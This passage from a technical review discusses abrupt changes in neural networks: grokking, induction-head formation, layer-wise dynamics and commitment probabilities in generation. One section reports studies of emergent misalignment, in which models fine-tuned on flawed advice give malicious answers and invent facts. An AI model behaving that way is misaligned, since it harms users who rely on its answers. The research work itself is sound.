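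Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tried a method that doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. Their main task was to decide whether two numbers have the same parity. At hundreds of points along the plateau, they copied the full training state, including the optimizer's memory, and raised or lowered the copy's weight decay for 500 steps. They then returned the weight decay to its original value and recorded how much earlier or later the copy generalised than the original run. In one run, the network had fitted its training set by step 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around step 9,600. When the changes came before about step 5,000, their effect on the timing of generalisation didn't vary consistently with the change in weight decay. Starting somewhere between steps 5,000 and 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance, larger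 increases in weight decay reliably made the network generalise earlier, and larger decreases made it generalise later.

A pulse changes the rule for only 500 steps, so any effect that remains thousands of steps later must be stored in the state. To identify the effect, Lin and Wang took the weights of the altered and original runs when each reached the same test accuracy, and mixed them in varying proportions. After early pulses, some mixtures performed much worse than either network, while after late pulses the mixtures performed about as well. Apparently, early pulses could send training to a different solution, while late ones mostly changed when it got there. On this task, the familiar measures gave little warning of the fall in test loss. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 steps earlier, and the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of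 the plateau.

These results come from tiny networks. For the main task, 105 of 1,000 runs had a long plateau, a single sharp rise and a high final accuracy, and Lin and Wang analysed only the first 30 of these. But the same pattern appeared in all 16 runs of a modular addition task, where they did not select runs this way.

The shape of the loss landscape may offer another early sign. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that, on modular arithmetic, the curvature at right angles to the path of the weights grew 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. A single direction captured 68% to 83% of the variance along the path. This is weaker evidence of motion along a line than it looks, because a random walk in a space of very many dimensions already has about 61% of its variance along one direction.

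Grokking may not have a single cause. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a model simple enough to solve and show that the starting weights, signal strength, weight decay, number of examples and input dimension can produce similar-looking curves through different mechanisms. Interventions are therefore more informative than curves. Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, and correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised loses the ability when training continues on too small a dataset. The experimenter does change the rule by switching to the smaller dataset, because the dataset is part of the rule.

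### Induction heads and the in-context learning score

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Kowalski" followed "Anna" earlier in a text and "Anna" has just appeared again, the head attends to "Kowalski" and raises its score as the next token. This normally takes two layers. A head in a lower layer adds information about the previous token to each position, and the induction head in a higher layer attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one.

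*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) connected the formation of induction heads with a short stretch of training in which the loss curve has a bump and models become much better at using their context. To measure that improvement, it defines an in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a context minus the loss at the 50th. In a made-up example, one checkpoint has a loss of 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.9 at the 500th, and a later checkpoint has 3.5 and 3.1. The score falls from −0.1 to −0.4 because the 450 extra tokens reduce the later checkpoint's loss more.

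This transition happens over training steps. Each score compares two token positions at fixed weights, and the score changes suddenly between checkpoints. Nothing abrupt has to happen between the 50th and the 500th token. The two axes are easy to confuse, partly because researchers often measure training progress in tokens too, meaning the amount of training text processed so far. One step of Pythia's training uses about 2.1 million tokens, so "6 billion tokens" refers to roughly step 3,000, not a position in a text.

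After the transition, the score is nearly the same for every model, from a tiny two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters, and further training hardly changes it. This result depends little on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. The score is therefore a good order parameter for the transition but a poor measure of a model's capability.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) follows the formation of an induction head in a small model whose weights reduce to 19 parameters. Three of them grew large during training, and together they form the head. One links each label to the item before it, another finds the label that belongs to the current item, and the third outputs that label. The loss fell as these three grew, but there is stronger evidence that they are the ones that matter: the head still formed, and slightly faster, when the other parameters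 were removed. In full language models, the number of relevant coordinates is unknown. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), earlier work found that induction heads form very early at every model size, as long as the model has at least two layers and more than one attention head.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined checkpoints of three published models that each use about a billion parameters per token (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE). One measurement was the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across 2,000 test sequences. In the strongest induction head of Pythia 1B, it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. At 1.07 billion tokens, the head still attended to the correct position only 4 times as much as to others, but at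 6.3 billion the factor was 172. The participation ratio also rises in heads that go on to do other jobs, so a rise suggests that a head is specialising but doesn't show in what. Xu's main series has no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate check at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens) found a factor of 125 in the model's strongest induction head at that point. Strong induction was therefore present well before 6.3 billion tokens, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it developed abruptly or steadily.

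The models kept the ability after many of the heads that first provided it had stopped doing so. Of all the heads that were induction heads either at the first checkpoint of the main series to have any or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended to the correct position 165 and 156 times as much as to others, but these factors fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Someone tracking a single head would have seen the ability disappear, although the model as a whole kept it. Some of the fading heads had taken on a supporting role. They had become detectors of repeated tokens, and the model still performed worse when Xu removed them.

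Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in the sample, at 117 and 264 billion training tokens. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition. The interval covers only about 5% of the run on a linear axis, but it is longer than all the training before it, and we can't tell from the data whether the change took the whole interval or a small part of it. OLMo had three strong induction heads by 23 billion tokens, when none of its heads was a sink, so the appearance of induction heads and the jump in sinks are separate events in training.

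### Misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Since 2025, researchers have reported that fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as bad financial advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. They call this emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) test how robust three claims they attribute to earlier work are: that the change is abrupt, that a rotation in the weights accompanies it, and that a little training on good data reverses it.

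They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with about 14 billion parameters, using adapters. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to one or more of them. One set of runs used a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, and another used adapters of rank 32 throughout the model. The data were 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky (bad) and a safe (good) answer. Some runs trained on bad, then good, then bad answers, and others on good, bad, good. At intervals they asked the fine-tuned model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

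Rao and colleagues ordered the phases to test for hysteresis, the effect that keeps the ball in its new well after the push that moved it there has weakened. The first results suggested strong hysteresis. Risky answers made the model misaligned, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment rate, and a second round of risky answers then had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths were matched, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. The apparent hysteresis therefore came from a difference between the datasets. Rao and colleagues saw similar trends with medical advice, but they tested only one base model and didn't establish why length mattered so much.

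To look for the reported rotation, they drew arrows from the adapter at step t to the adapter five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine similarity between the arrows is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself. In the first bad phase it spiked at about step 200, but misalignment didn't rise at the same time, and no such spike marked the later changes of phase. The comparison with misalignment is weaker because the spike comes from a run with the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment curve is labelled as coming from the larger adapters. Even so, the similarity rose and fell in every phase, whether the model was getting better or worse, so it would be a poor warning signal.

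A finer series of checkpoints suggests that different kinds of bad behaviour start at different times. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family every two steps. When they fine-tuned it on flawed medical data, it began making up facts at step 2 and giving malicious answers around steps 14 to 16, and the malicious answers increased more gradually. When they used flawed mathematical data, it made up facts but hardly ever gave malicious answers. They propose using invented facts as an early warning and say these appear 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers, but the starting points they list are only six or seven checkpoints apart. The two traits also have separate scoring scales, so invented facts may have crossed their threshold first partly because their scale is more sensitive.

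These changes last because they are in the weights, but they don't affect all prompts equally. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmful datasets, in twelve combinations of model and data. They first measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's residual stream. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. They calculated this for groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, so distance probably predicts the answer to a single prompt less well. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. The misalignment rate measured at a checkpoint therefore depends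 on the test questions, and a small set close to the training data can make a partial change look complete.

### Oscillation without a switch

The weights can also move in a regular pattern without any switch in behaviour. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ equals 2/η, that factor is −1, and the weights land on opposite sides of the valley at alternate steps. Full-batch training often settles close to this limit, called the edge of stability. In a small transformer, Farid measured several curvatures 5% to 14% above 2/η, but the curvature along the actual step equalled 2/η and training didn't diverge. The loss can keep falling over longer stretches while the weights alternate, and the model's answers needn't alternate with them.

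Such an oscillation could produce a false positive in the cosine test described above. If the weights alternate between two points, the adapters five steps before and five steps after any step both lie on the other side of the valley. Both arrows then point the same way, and the cosine is +1, the value for a complete reversal. With arrows six steps long, the same oscillation would add nothing to either arrow.

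## Can a network switch between layers of a single forward pass?

During a single pass through the layers, the token the model is about to produce can change abruptly. It's less clear that this is a switch between two behaviours, because the pass is too short for either to last long.

### A layer as one step of a differential equation

A differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t) gives the speed of x at each moment. The simplest way to solve one on a computer is Euler's method, which computes the speed at the current point, moves at that speed for a short time h, and repeats:

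x ← x + h f(x, t).

With h = 1, this has the same form as the layer rule xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ). We can therefore treat a stack of layers as an approximate numerical solution of a differential equation, with depth as time. According to Farid, researchers noticed this for residual networks in 2017, and the observation led to networks with continuous depth. Several methods for stabilising transformers also amount to choosing a step size.

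Treating layers as time steps of a differential equation is most useful when the steps are small, because the stack then behaves like a smooth flow. Large steps can do things that no flow can. For example, the exact solution of dx/dt = −2x starting at x = 1 falls to 0.14 after one unit of time and never reaches zero, but a single Euler step of size 1 takes x from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1. If the sign of x represented the choice between two tokens, the Euler step would reverse that choice and the exact solution would not.

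The steps between layers in real models aren't tiny. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, predicted each layer's output in Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer model, by assuming that the layer did nothing. On exam questions from five subjects, this prediction was off by an average of 24.5% of the vector's length. Farid adds that a trained residual network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper only if its starting weights and the scale of its layers' outputs meet certain conditions.

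Even a perfect match wouldn't give the network attractors, because each layer would still have its own weights and the run would still be short. Researchers therefore use quantities that make sense over a finite run. One is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent,

Λ = (1/L) ln σ,

where L is the number of layers and σ is the largest factor by which the whole stack can stretch a tiny change in its input. Farid measured 0.58 in the finished Pythia model with 160 million parameters, up from 0.45 before training. Over 12 layers this comes to a factor of about 1,000 in the most sensitive direction, though part of that is the general growth of the residual stream with depth. The exponent can also replace the boundary between two basins. Farid cites work by Storm and colleagues (2023) on simple image-style classifiers without attention, in which ridges of large exponents separated the inputs of one class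 from those of another. Two inputs on opposite sides of a ridge start close together and end far apart, and no attractor is needed to say so.

Most causes of sudden change in the double well have no direct counterpart in a single forward pass. Without noise, nothing can push the state over a barrier at random, and a slowly changing parameter cannot remove an attractor that the state was in. The state can still plateau and then jump, because it can change little over some layers and a lot over the next.

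### The layer at which a prediction forms

The logit lens shows how a prediction forms across layers. After each layer, it passes the residual stream at the last position straight to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers, to get a provisional prediction. The tuned lens refines this method by first applying a learned translation for each layer, because the same direction can have different meanings at different depths.

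Suppose a model has four layers and we track the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". The difference starts at zero, and the layers add −2, −1, +0.5 and +4 to it.

| Layer | Contribution | Running total | Probability of "Sorry" if these were the only two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | 5% |
| 3 | +0.5 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 4 | +4 | +1.5 | 82% |

"Sure" is ahead through the first three layers, and the sign of the total changes only at the last. Here the layer with the largest contribution also changes the sign, but that doesn't always happen. With contributions of −3, +2.9, +0.2 and 0, the running totals are −3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1. The sign changes at layer 3, so the decoded token does switch there, but saying "the model switched at layer 3" would be misleading about the computation, because layer 2 contributed 2.9 of the 3.1 increase.

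Recording only the leading token can also make a steady change look abrupt, for the same reason that an all-or-nothing accuracy score can. Farid cites Belrose and colleagues (2023), who found that predictions decoded from intermediate layers improve gradually. The exact layer number may not matter much either, because according to other work Farid cites, deleting or swapping middle layers does much less damage than changing the first or last ones.

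The decoded series records how a single prediction forms. The provisional "Sure" after layer 3 is never output, and the prediction for the next token forms anew from the bottom layer. If the model refuses for three paragraphs, this happens hundreds of times. The refusal persists because the text already contains an apology, or because the weights make refusal likely in such contexts, and neither the text nor the weights change during a forward pass.

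Later positions can attend to the intermediate vectors, so whatever produced the provisional "Sure" could still influence a later token. A readout at a single position can't show whether it does.

### Pushing the state off its path

Researchers can test for attractor-like behaviour by shifting the residual stream vector at one layer and tracking how the remaining layers change it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. They first recorded the vector at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, before the attention and before the MLP in every layer, which gave 64 vectors per passage. The paths followed a common pattern in which successive vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions, but the distance between them grew, most steeply in the last third of the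 model.

To perturb the model, they found the two directions that captured the most variance across all these vectors and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane. They converted each point back into a full vector and substituted it for the model's own vector at a chosen layer. The baseline was a single prompt, the computer's refusal in *2001: A Space Odyssey* ("I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.").

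The paths tended to return towards the unperturbed one after a move at layer 7, 15 or 23. They varied widely after a move at layer 0, often ending far from the unperturbed path, and moves at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which fits poorly with the failure to return at layer 0 and the recovery at layer 23.

Both failures are to be expected. At layer 0 the vector is little more than the last token's embedding, so moving it is like changing the token. At layer 31 the network has hardly any layers left in which to recover.

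The recoveries in the middle are more informative, because a residual stream doesn't lose an offset by itself. If the later layers added exactly what they would have added anyway, a displaced vector would stay displaced by the same amount to the end. To bring it back, they have to cancel part of the displacement. Fernando and Guitchounts call this self-correction and compare it to a "pseudo-attractor". The "pseudo" is needed because layers can bring different paths together without there being any value where the paths would come to rest. Suppose four layers each move a number halfway towards a target, and the targets are 1, 5, 2 and 8. Starting at 0 gives 0.5, 2.75, 2.4 and 5.2, while starting at 16 gives 8.5, 6.75, 4.4 and 6.2. The gap between the two paths halves at every layer, from 16 to 1, even though the target keeps changing. This is called contraction, and a few dozen layers of it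 are enough to explain a recovery.

The test also checks for a return only in the plane, which leaves 4,094 other dimensions unchecked. Converting a grid point back into a full vector fills those dimensions with average values, which erases most of what the vector held about the prompt. Since the 1,000 passages followed similar paths, a perturbed state could return to that shared path without recovering anything specific to its prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts say that such large changes may not show how a model responds to subtler ones, and suggest adding noise or swapping in vectors from other inputs.

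A test for a switch would also need two possible outcomes, because a return to a single path is evidence of stability, not of switching between two behaviours. One could take a prompt that the model refuses and a similar one that it answers, run the remaining layers from points along the line between their vectors at layer 15, and see whether the outputs fall into two groups with a sharp boundary.

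The same study reports "unstable periodic orbits". Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each of the 4,096 numbers against its own rate of change over depth, and the curves made an average of 10.74 full rotations, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled. But a value rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative, so anything that goes up and down over the layers will tend to circle on such a plot. A periodic orbit also has to return to the same state under the same rule, but many of the curves spiralled outwards and each layer applies its own rule.

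### One linear map for most of the layers

The objection about separate weights would be weaker if the layers did nearly the same thing. Kayal and Dashti fitted a single matrix A to predict every layer's output from its input (hₗ₊₁ ≈ A hₗ). They fitted a separate matrix for each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark, using 100 questions per subject. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average error was 18.4% of the vector's length.

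The fit, measured as 1 minus the squared relative error, varied greatly with depth. A perfect fit scores 1. The score was −0.04 for the first layer, 0.35 for the second and 0.48 for the third, then about 0.99 for most of the stack, and 0.73 for the last layer. Six other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Apparently, the middle of a transformer is close to linear and the strongly nonlinear steps are at the two ends.

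These scores look better than they are, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. On the five subjects for which Kayal and Dashti made the comparison, the matrix had an error of 19.0%, against 24.5% for assuming that nothing changes, or about 0.96 and 0.94 on the scale above. The best error for a nonlinear alternative was 64%, far worse than assuming no change, so it fitted too poorly to show how much nonlinearity there is.

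If one matrix did govern the middle layers, they couldn't have two separate attractors. A linear rule that leaves two points unchanged also leaves every point on the line through them unchanged, so a state nudged along that line stays where the nudge put it, and neither point attracts it. Any choice between two basins would have to come from the part of the state that the matrix fails to predict. That part is 5% to 15% of the vector's length in the middle layers, which could easily determine which of two tokens has the higher logit. Each prediction also started from the true state at the previous layer, so the errors couldn't build up over thirty layers.

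Kayal and Dashti then used the matrices as fingerprints of subjects. For each subject, they kept the 50 directions that contributed most to the paths and compared these sets across subjects. A subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as the humanities, 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. Fingerprints from two halves of the same subject's questions matched 97% of the time. They didn't compare this with a static summary, such as the average vector for each subject, and say one might do as well. The result shows that the states differ by topic, but not yet that the layers transform different topics in different ways.

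### Reading right and wrong from the path

If a forward pass took a different route when an answer was wrong, the route could be used to detect the error even without attractors. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a question together with a candidate answer and recorded the change each layer made at each token. They trained a small recurrent network on one set of questions to classify answers as correct or incorrect from the sequence of these changes, and tested it on others.

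Simple measures of the path, such as its speed, acceleration and curvature, didn't predict correctness consistently across datasets. The trained classifier did better. The table gives the controls and the classifier's average accuracy on unseen datasets after training on ARC-Challenge or ARC-Easy, two sets of school science questions.

| What the classifier of Damirchi and colleagues reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
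|---|---|---|
| State at one middle layer (linear probe) | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Changes at one middle layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Changes at all layers, last token only | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Changes at all layers and tokens, order ignored | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Changes at all layers and tokens, in order | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| States at all layers and tokens, in order | 83.6% | 76.6% |

The order of the changes evidently matters, as ignoring it lowers the score by 4 to 6 points. But the full sequence runs through all the layers at the first token, then returns to the bottom layer for the second, and so on, so it mixes the layer axis with the token axis. The version that uses only the last token stays on the layer axis, and it beats the one-layer probe by 3 to 5 points. Including more layers therefore helps, although on ARC-Challenge a larger part of the gain came from including the other tokens.

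Damirchi and colleagues argue that the changes between layers are more informative than the states because subtracting neighbouring layers removes fixed traces of the wording, but their own comparison is mixed. The states did better after training on ARC-Challenge and about equally well after ARC-Easy. The changes did better only after training on OpenBookQA, by 76.8% to 69.9%. The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge also scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the one trained on BoolQ scored 85.1%. A method that had only learned to recognise correct answers shouldn't do so much better without training on the task, so something about the format may be helping it.

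A follow-up, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), tested the changes-only classifier against a stronger probe, whose layer the researchers chose on validation data. After training on ARC-Challenge, the changes alone scored 63.2% on unseen reasoning sets and the probe 64.1%. With each of five other training sets the changes were ahead, by 3 to 13 points. (The figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the test sets differ and an item here counts only if the correct answer outscores every wrong one.)

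The follow-up's own detector adds two partial descriptions of the state's position. One records which of 128 learned regions contains the state at the answer's last token. The other records the direction, but not the length, of the vectors at six middle-to-late layers. With these added to the changes, the detector scored 75.2% after training on ARC-Challenge. Across the training sets, it scored 7 to 12 points higher than with the changes alone. Making the changes-only classifier four times as wide didn't close the gap. The researchers also checked how much of an answer's wording they could reconstruct from each description. They dropped two datasets on which always picking the shortest answer scored 88.8% and 95.9%.

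So a state's location matters as well as its movement, as expected in any system where the update depends on the state. Neither paper identifies a layer at which a correct path becomes an incorrect one. In both, the model reads answers that someone else supplied, so the paths may begin to differ at the first word where the answers differ. Damirchi and colleagues point out that reasoning errors that arise while a model generates its own text are a separate problem.

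### Do tokens gather together over depth?

The state over depth includes the vectors at every position, and attention pulls these towards one another. Mathematicians have studied a simplified version in which each token is a point on a sphere and moves towards a weighted average of the others, with more weight on those that already point in a similar direction. In two dimensions, a token's position is just an angle ψ. If all the weights are equal, the rule for n tokens is

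dψᵢ/dt = (1/n) Σⱼ sin(ψⱼ − ψᵢ).

This is a special case of the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe how metronomes on a shared board synchronise. With two tokens, the angle δ between them obeys dδ/dt = −sin δ. If they start 90 degrees apart, they are 40 degrees apart after one unit of time and less than one degree apart after six. Farid describes proofs by Geshkovski and colleagues that the tokens in such models end up in clusters for a broad range of attention weights, and at a single point in the simplest cases. When attention strongly favours similar tokens, several clusters form first and can persist for an exponentially long time before they merge, so a model of ordinary depth might run out of layers while they are still apart.

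Here the theory does have an attractor, because it applies the same attention rule at every moment and runs for unlimited time. A real transformer has neither property, and it also has MLPs, so the prediction needs a test. Farid measured how closely the token vectors align in GPT-2 small on 20 prompts. The measure is the length of the average token vector after each vector is scaled to length 1. It is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are spread evenly over all directions. With random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the 12 layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it was already 0.81 before the first layer and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

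The tokens in the trained model are therefore strongly aligned throughout, but they don't gather together as they pass through the layers. A value of 0.8 still allows the tokens to differ. For a long text, it means an average cosine similarity of about 0.64 between pairs of tokens, which could come from one large shared component and smaller ones that distinguish them. If the vectors merged completely, the model would have to make the same prediction at every position. Farid suggests that the learned weights and the MLPs may oppose the clustering, much as different natural speeds keep metronomes out of step, but hasn't tested this. So a change that looks like a transition over depth in an idealised or untrained network may be absent from the trained one.

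### Models that repeat the same block

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, pass the residual stream through the same block of layers many times. If g is the block and c the input, which stays fixed, the rule is

xₖ₊₁ = g(xₖ, c).

Because the rule is the same on every pass and the loop can in principle continue indefinitely, fixed points, cycles and attractors over depth have their ordinary definitions. In the earlier example, where each layer moves a number halfway towards a target, 8 would be an attractor if every layer had a target of 8.

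Researchers can tell the main possibilities apart by recording the state after each pass. If the state approaches a fixed point, the distance between successive states shrinks towards zero. In a cycle of length three, successive states stay apart, but each state comes to match the one three passes earlier. If the state instead keeps moving in roughly one direction, it is drifting. Very slow drift can look like convergence, so researchers need to run many passes. Restarting from slightly displaced states then shows whether a fixed point or cycle attracts nearby states, and a return would be much stronger evidence of an attractor here than it was in Llama. Farid proposes plotting each state against a later one to find periodic orbits in looped models, and asks whether such orbits would contribute to the computation.

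A loop could also switch in the full sense. Suppose the repeated block is the toy system u ← u − 0.1(u³ − u), which has attractors at −1 and +1. If u starts at 0.01, it grows by about 10% per pass at first. It reaches only 0.03 after 12 passes, takes more than 40 to pass 0.5, and then moves quickly towards 1. The output would therefore be very different after 12 passes and after 60. Both outputs come from one trajectory, whereas an ordinary 12-layer model and an ordinary 60-layer model are separate systems. The number of passes is therefore a real time axis, even though an engineer may also set it.

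Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, builds a network around this idea, with depth as time and token position as space. The network isn't a transformer. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by one learned rule, and each cell sees only its neighbours within some radius r:

hₜ₊₁(x) = f(hₜ(x − r), …, hₜ(x + r)).

The rule repeats until the row stops changing. Wei derives this design from three postulates: information travels at a limited speed, the same rule applies at every place and time, and the state returns to discrete attractors after small disturbances. An ordinary transformer breaks the first two, because attention can connect distant tokens within one layer and each layer has its own weights.

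Addition shows how this arrangement works. In 2345 + 1234 there are no carries, so the row can settle almost at once. In 9999 + 1, a carry has to travel from the right end to the left, and it can move at most r places per step. A carry across a thousand digits therefore needs at least 1000/r steps, and the network has to keep running until it arrives. A fixed stack of local layers would have too few layers for a long enough carry. Wei reports that a network trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits was 100% accurate on numbers with a million digits.

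That result is striking, but it comes from a task with an exact local rule and doesn't show whether looped language models settle in the same way. The attractors are also partly built in, because the design forces the states into discrete symbols when the trained network runs. And the network still settles only on the answer to one input. If a language model looped its layers to a fixed point before each token and started afresh for the next, each fixed point would determine only one prediction. A behaviour can outlast the forward pass only if something carries over, and in an ordinary language model that is the context.

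## Which switches happen from one token to the next?

The context carries a behaviour from one forward pass to the next and grows by one token per step. The new token can come from a supplied text or from the model's own sampler, and these two cases are different dynamical systems.

### Reading and generating

When a model reads a given text, its predictions don't affect what comes next. Suppose it has read "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Sydney" a probability of 60%. If the text continues with "Canberra", the mistake does no harm because the next prediction starts from the correct sentence. The text drives the network from outside. Ordinary pretraining works this way, since the model predicts each token from the training text and not from its own samples.

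When the model generates text, the sampler may draw "Sydney", and every later prediction then has a false sentence in its context. Small errors can grow because the model's output becomes part of its input. Researchers call this problem exposure bias, and Farid knows of no measurement of how fast these errors grow in language models.

A transformer computes the same vectors for a text whether it wrote the text or only read it (apart from rounding errors), because the vectors depend only on the weights and the tokens so far. A plot of hidden vectors along a finished transcript therefore can't show which of the two happened. If a human wrote a story that turns from a wedding to a murder, the model's predictions will turn as well, but the switch came from the human. Likewise, a model that reads a chorus forty times isn't stuck in a loop. To find out what the model would have written, we have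 to let it continue the text from various points.

### Why one hidden vector isn't the state

The top-layer vector at the newest position determines the probabilities of the next token, but not of the one after that. In every layer, each position produces a key and a value. A later position produces a query vector, compares it with all the earlier keys, and uses the matches to weight the values it adds up. The computation at the next position therefore depends on the stored keys and values of the whole context, so the path of the top-layer vector from token to token is not the trajectory of the system.

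Suppose the next word in each of two letters is "Anna", but one letter mentioned Anna Kowalski earlier and the other mentioned Anna Novak. The top-layer vectors could in principle be identical, since both only have to predict "Anna". One token later, attention retrieves "Kowalski" in one letter and "Novak" in the other. Identical vectors would then have led to different continuations, which can't happen if the vector is the state.

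The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each in every layer, or 18,432 numbers per token. After 1,000 tokens, it has stored about 18 million numbers, compared with 768 in the newest vector. The context determines all these numbers, so it is still enough to use the context as the state.

A recurrent neural network, the older design for processing text, works differently. It keeps one vector h of fixed size and updates it with each token w:

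hₙ₊₁ = F(hₙ, wₙ₊₁).

A recurrent network's hidden state h contains everything the network retains about the past, so h and the next token determine the next state. If the network uses greedy decoding and returns to an earlier h with the same latest token, it will repeat itself forever. This argument doesn't apply to a transformer, because its context keeps growing, so its hidden vector can return to an earlier value and then follow a different path.

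### The chance of where a text will end

A more useful coordinate for switches in generation is the commitment probability, q(s). Let B be a behaviour that a reader can recognise in a finished text, such as a refusal. Then q(s) is the chance that a text that has reached the context s will show B when it is finished, if the model continues with the same weights, temperature and stopping rule. Chemists use a similar quantity, the committor, to follow reactions. If B is refusal, q equals the refusal rate for the prompt before the first token and is either 0 or 1 once the text is finished.

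Every continuation has to pass through some next token w, so

q(s) = Σ p(w | s) · q(s, w),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and (s, w) is the context with w appended. The right-hand side is the expected value of q after the next token. As long as the model's own sampler draws the tokens, the expected next value of q therefore equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

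A prompt might have q = 0.20 and only two possible opening tokens. "Sorry" has probability 0.1 and raises q to 0.92, while "Sure" has probability 0.9 and lowers q to 0.12. The average q after the first token is 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.20, the same as before. A single draw changes q by +0.72 or −0.08, but over many replies the changes average out to zero.

The average of q over freely sampled replies therefore stays at 0.20 from the first token to the last. If average q climbs along the text, either someone selected the replies or the tokens didn't come from this sampler. In replies that end in a refusal, q must climb from 0.20 to 1, so a plot of refusals alone will always rise. Greedy decoding can also make average q drift, since it doesn't sample.

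The same equation limits how far one token can move q. If w has probability p, the change is (1 − p) times the difference between q after w and the average q after all the other tokens, so it can't be larger than 1 − p. "Sure" could have moved q by at most 0.1, and "Sorry" by up to 0.9. A token with a 99% chance of being drawn can't be a turning point, so a researcher can rule out many positions from the recorded probabilities alone. When somebody else writes the text, very improbable tokens can appear, and q can change by almost 1.

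None of this requires q to jump, though. The expected squared changes of q over the whole text add up to q(1 − q), which is 0.16 in the example. The opening token contributes 0.1 × 0.72² + 0.9 × 0.08², or about 0.058, a little over a third of the total. But q could also reach 0 or 1 in steps of 0.01, which would take 1,600 steps on average. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens in real models.

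The weights and the temperature stay fixed throughout, so the rule doesn't change and every jump in q is a movement of the state.

### Estimating it by resampling

Nobody can sum over all possible continuations, so researchers estimate q by resampling. They cut the text off at a given token, sample S continuations from the model, and count how often B occurs. Repeating this at every token gives a curve of q along one text. The standard error is √(q(1 − q)/S), which for q = 0.5 is 0.11 with 20 samples, 0.035 with 200 and 0.016 with 1,000. With 20 samples per position, neighbouring estimates will often differ by 0.2 even when q has not changed.

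In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied the method to GPT-3.5. They first generated an answer by greedy decoding. At each of its tokens, they took every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and weighted the results by the alternatives' probabilities, as in the equation above. They tracked the whole distribution of final answers, which amounts to one q for each possible answer. Analyzing each greedy answer took about a million tokens.

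One question asked for an actress born on 19 June 1972. For 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote that the actress born on that date was Mia Sara, who was born in another year, and the distribution over final answers collapsed onto her. In a physics question, the outcome stayed open until the model wrote the answer, 9.8, where the digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had 29%. In a word problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket, which is seemingly a stylistic choice.

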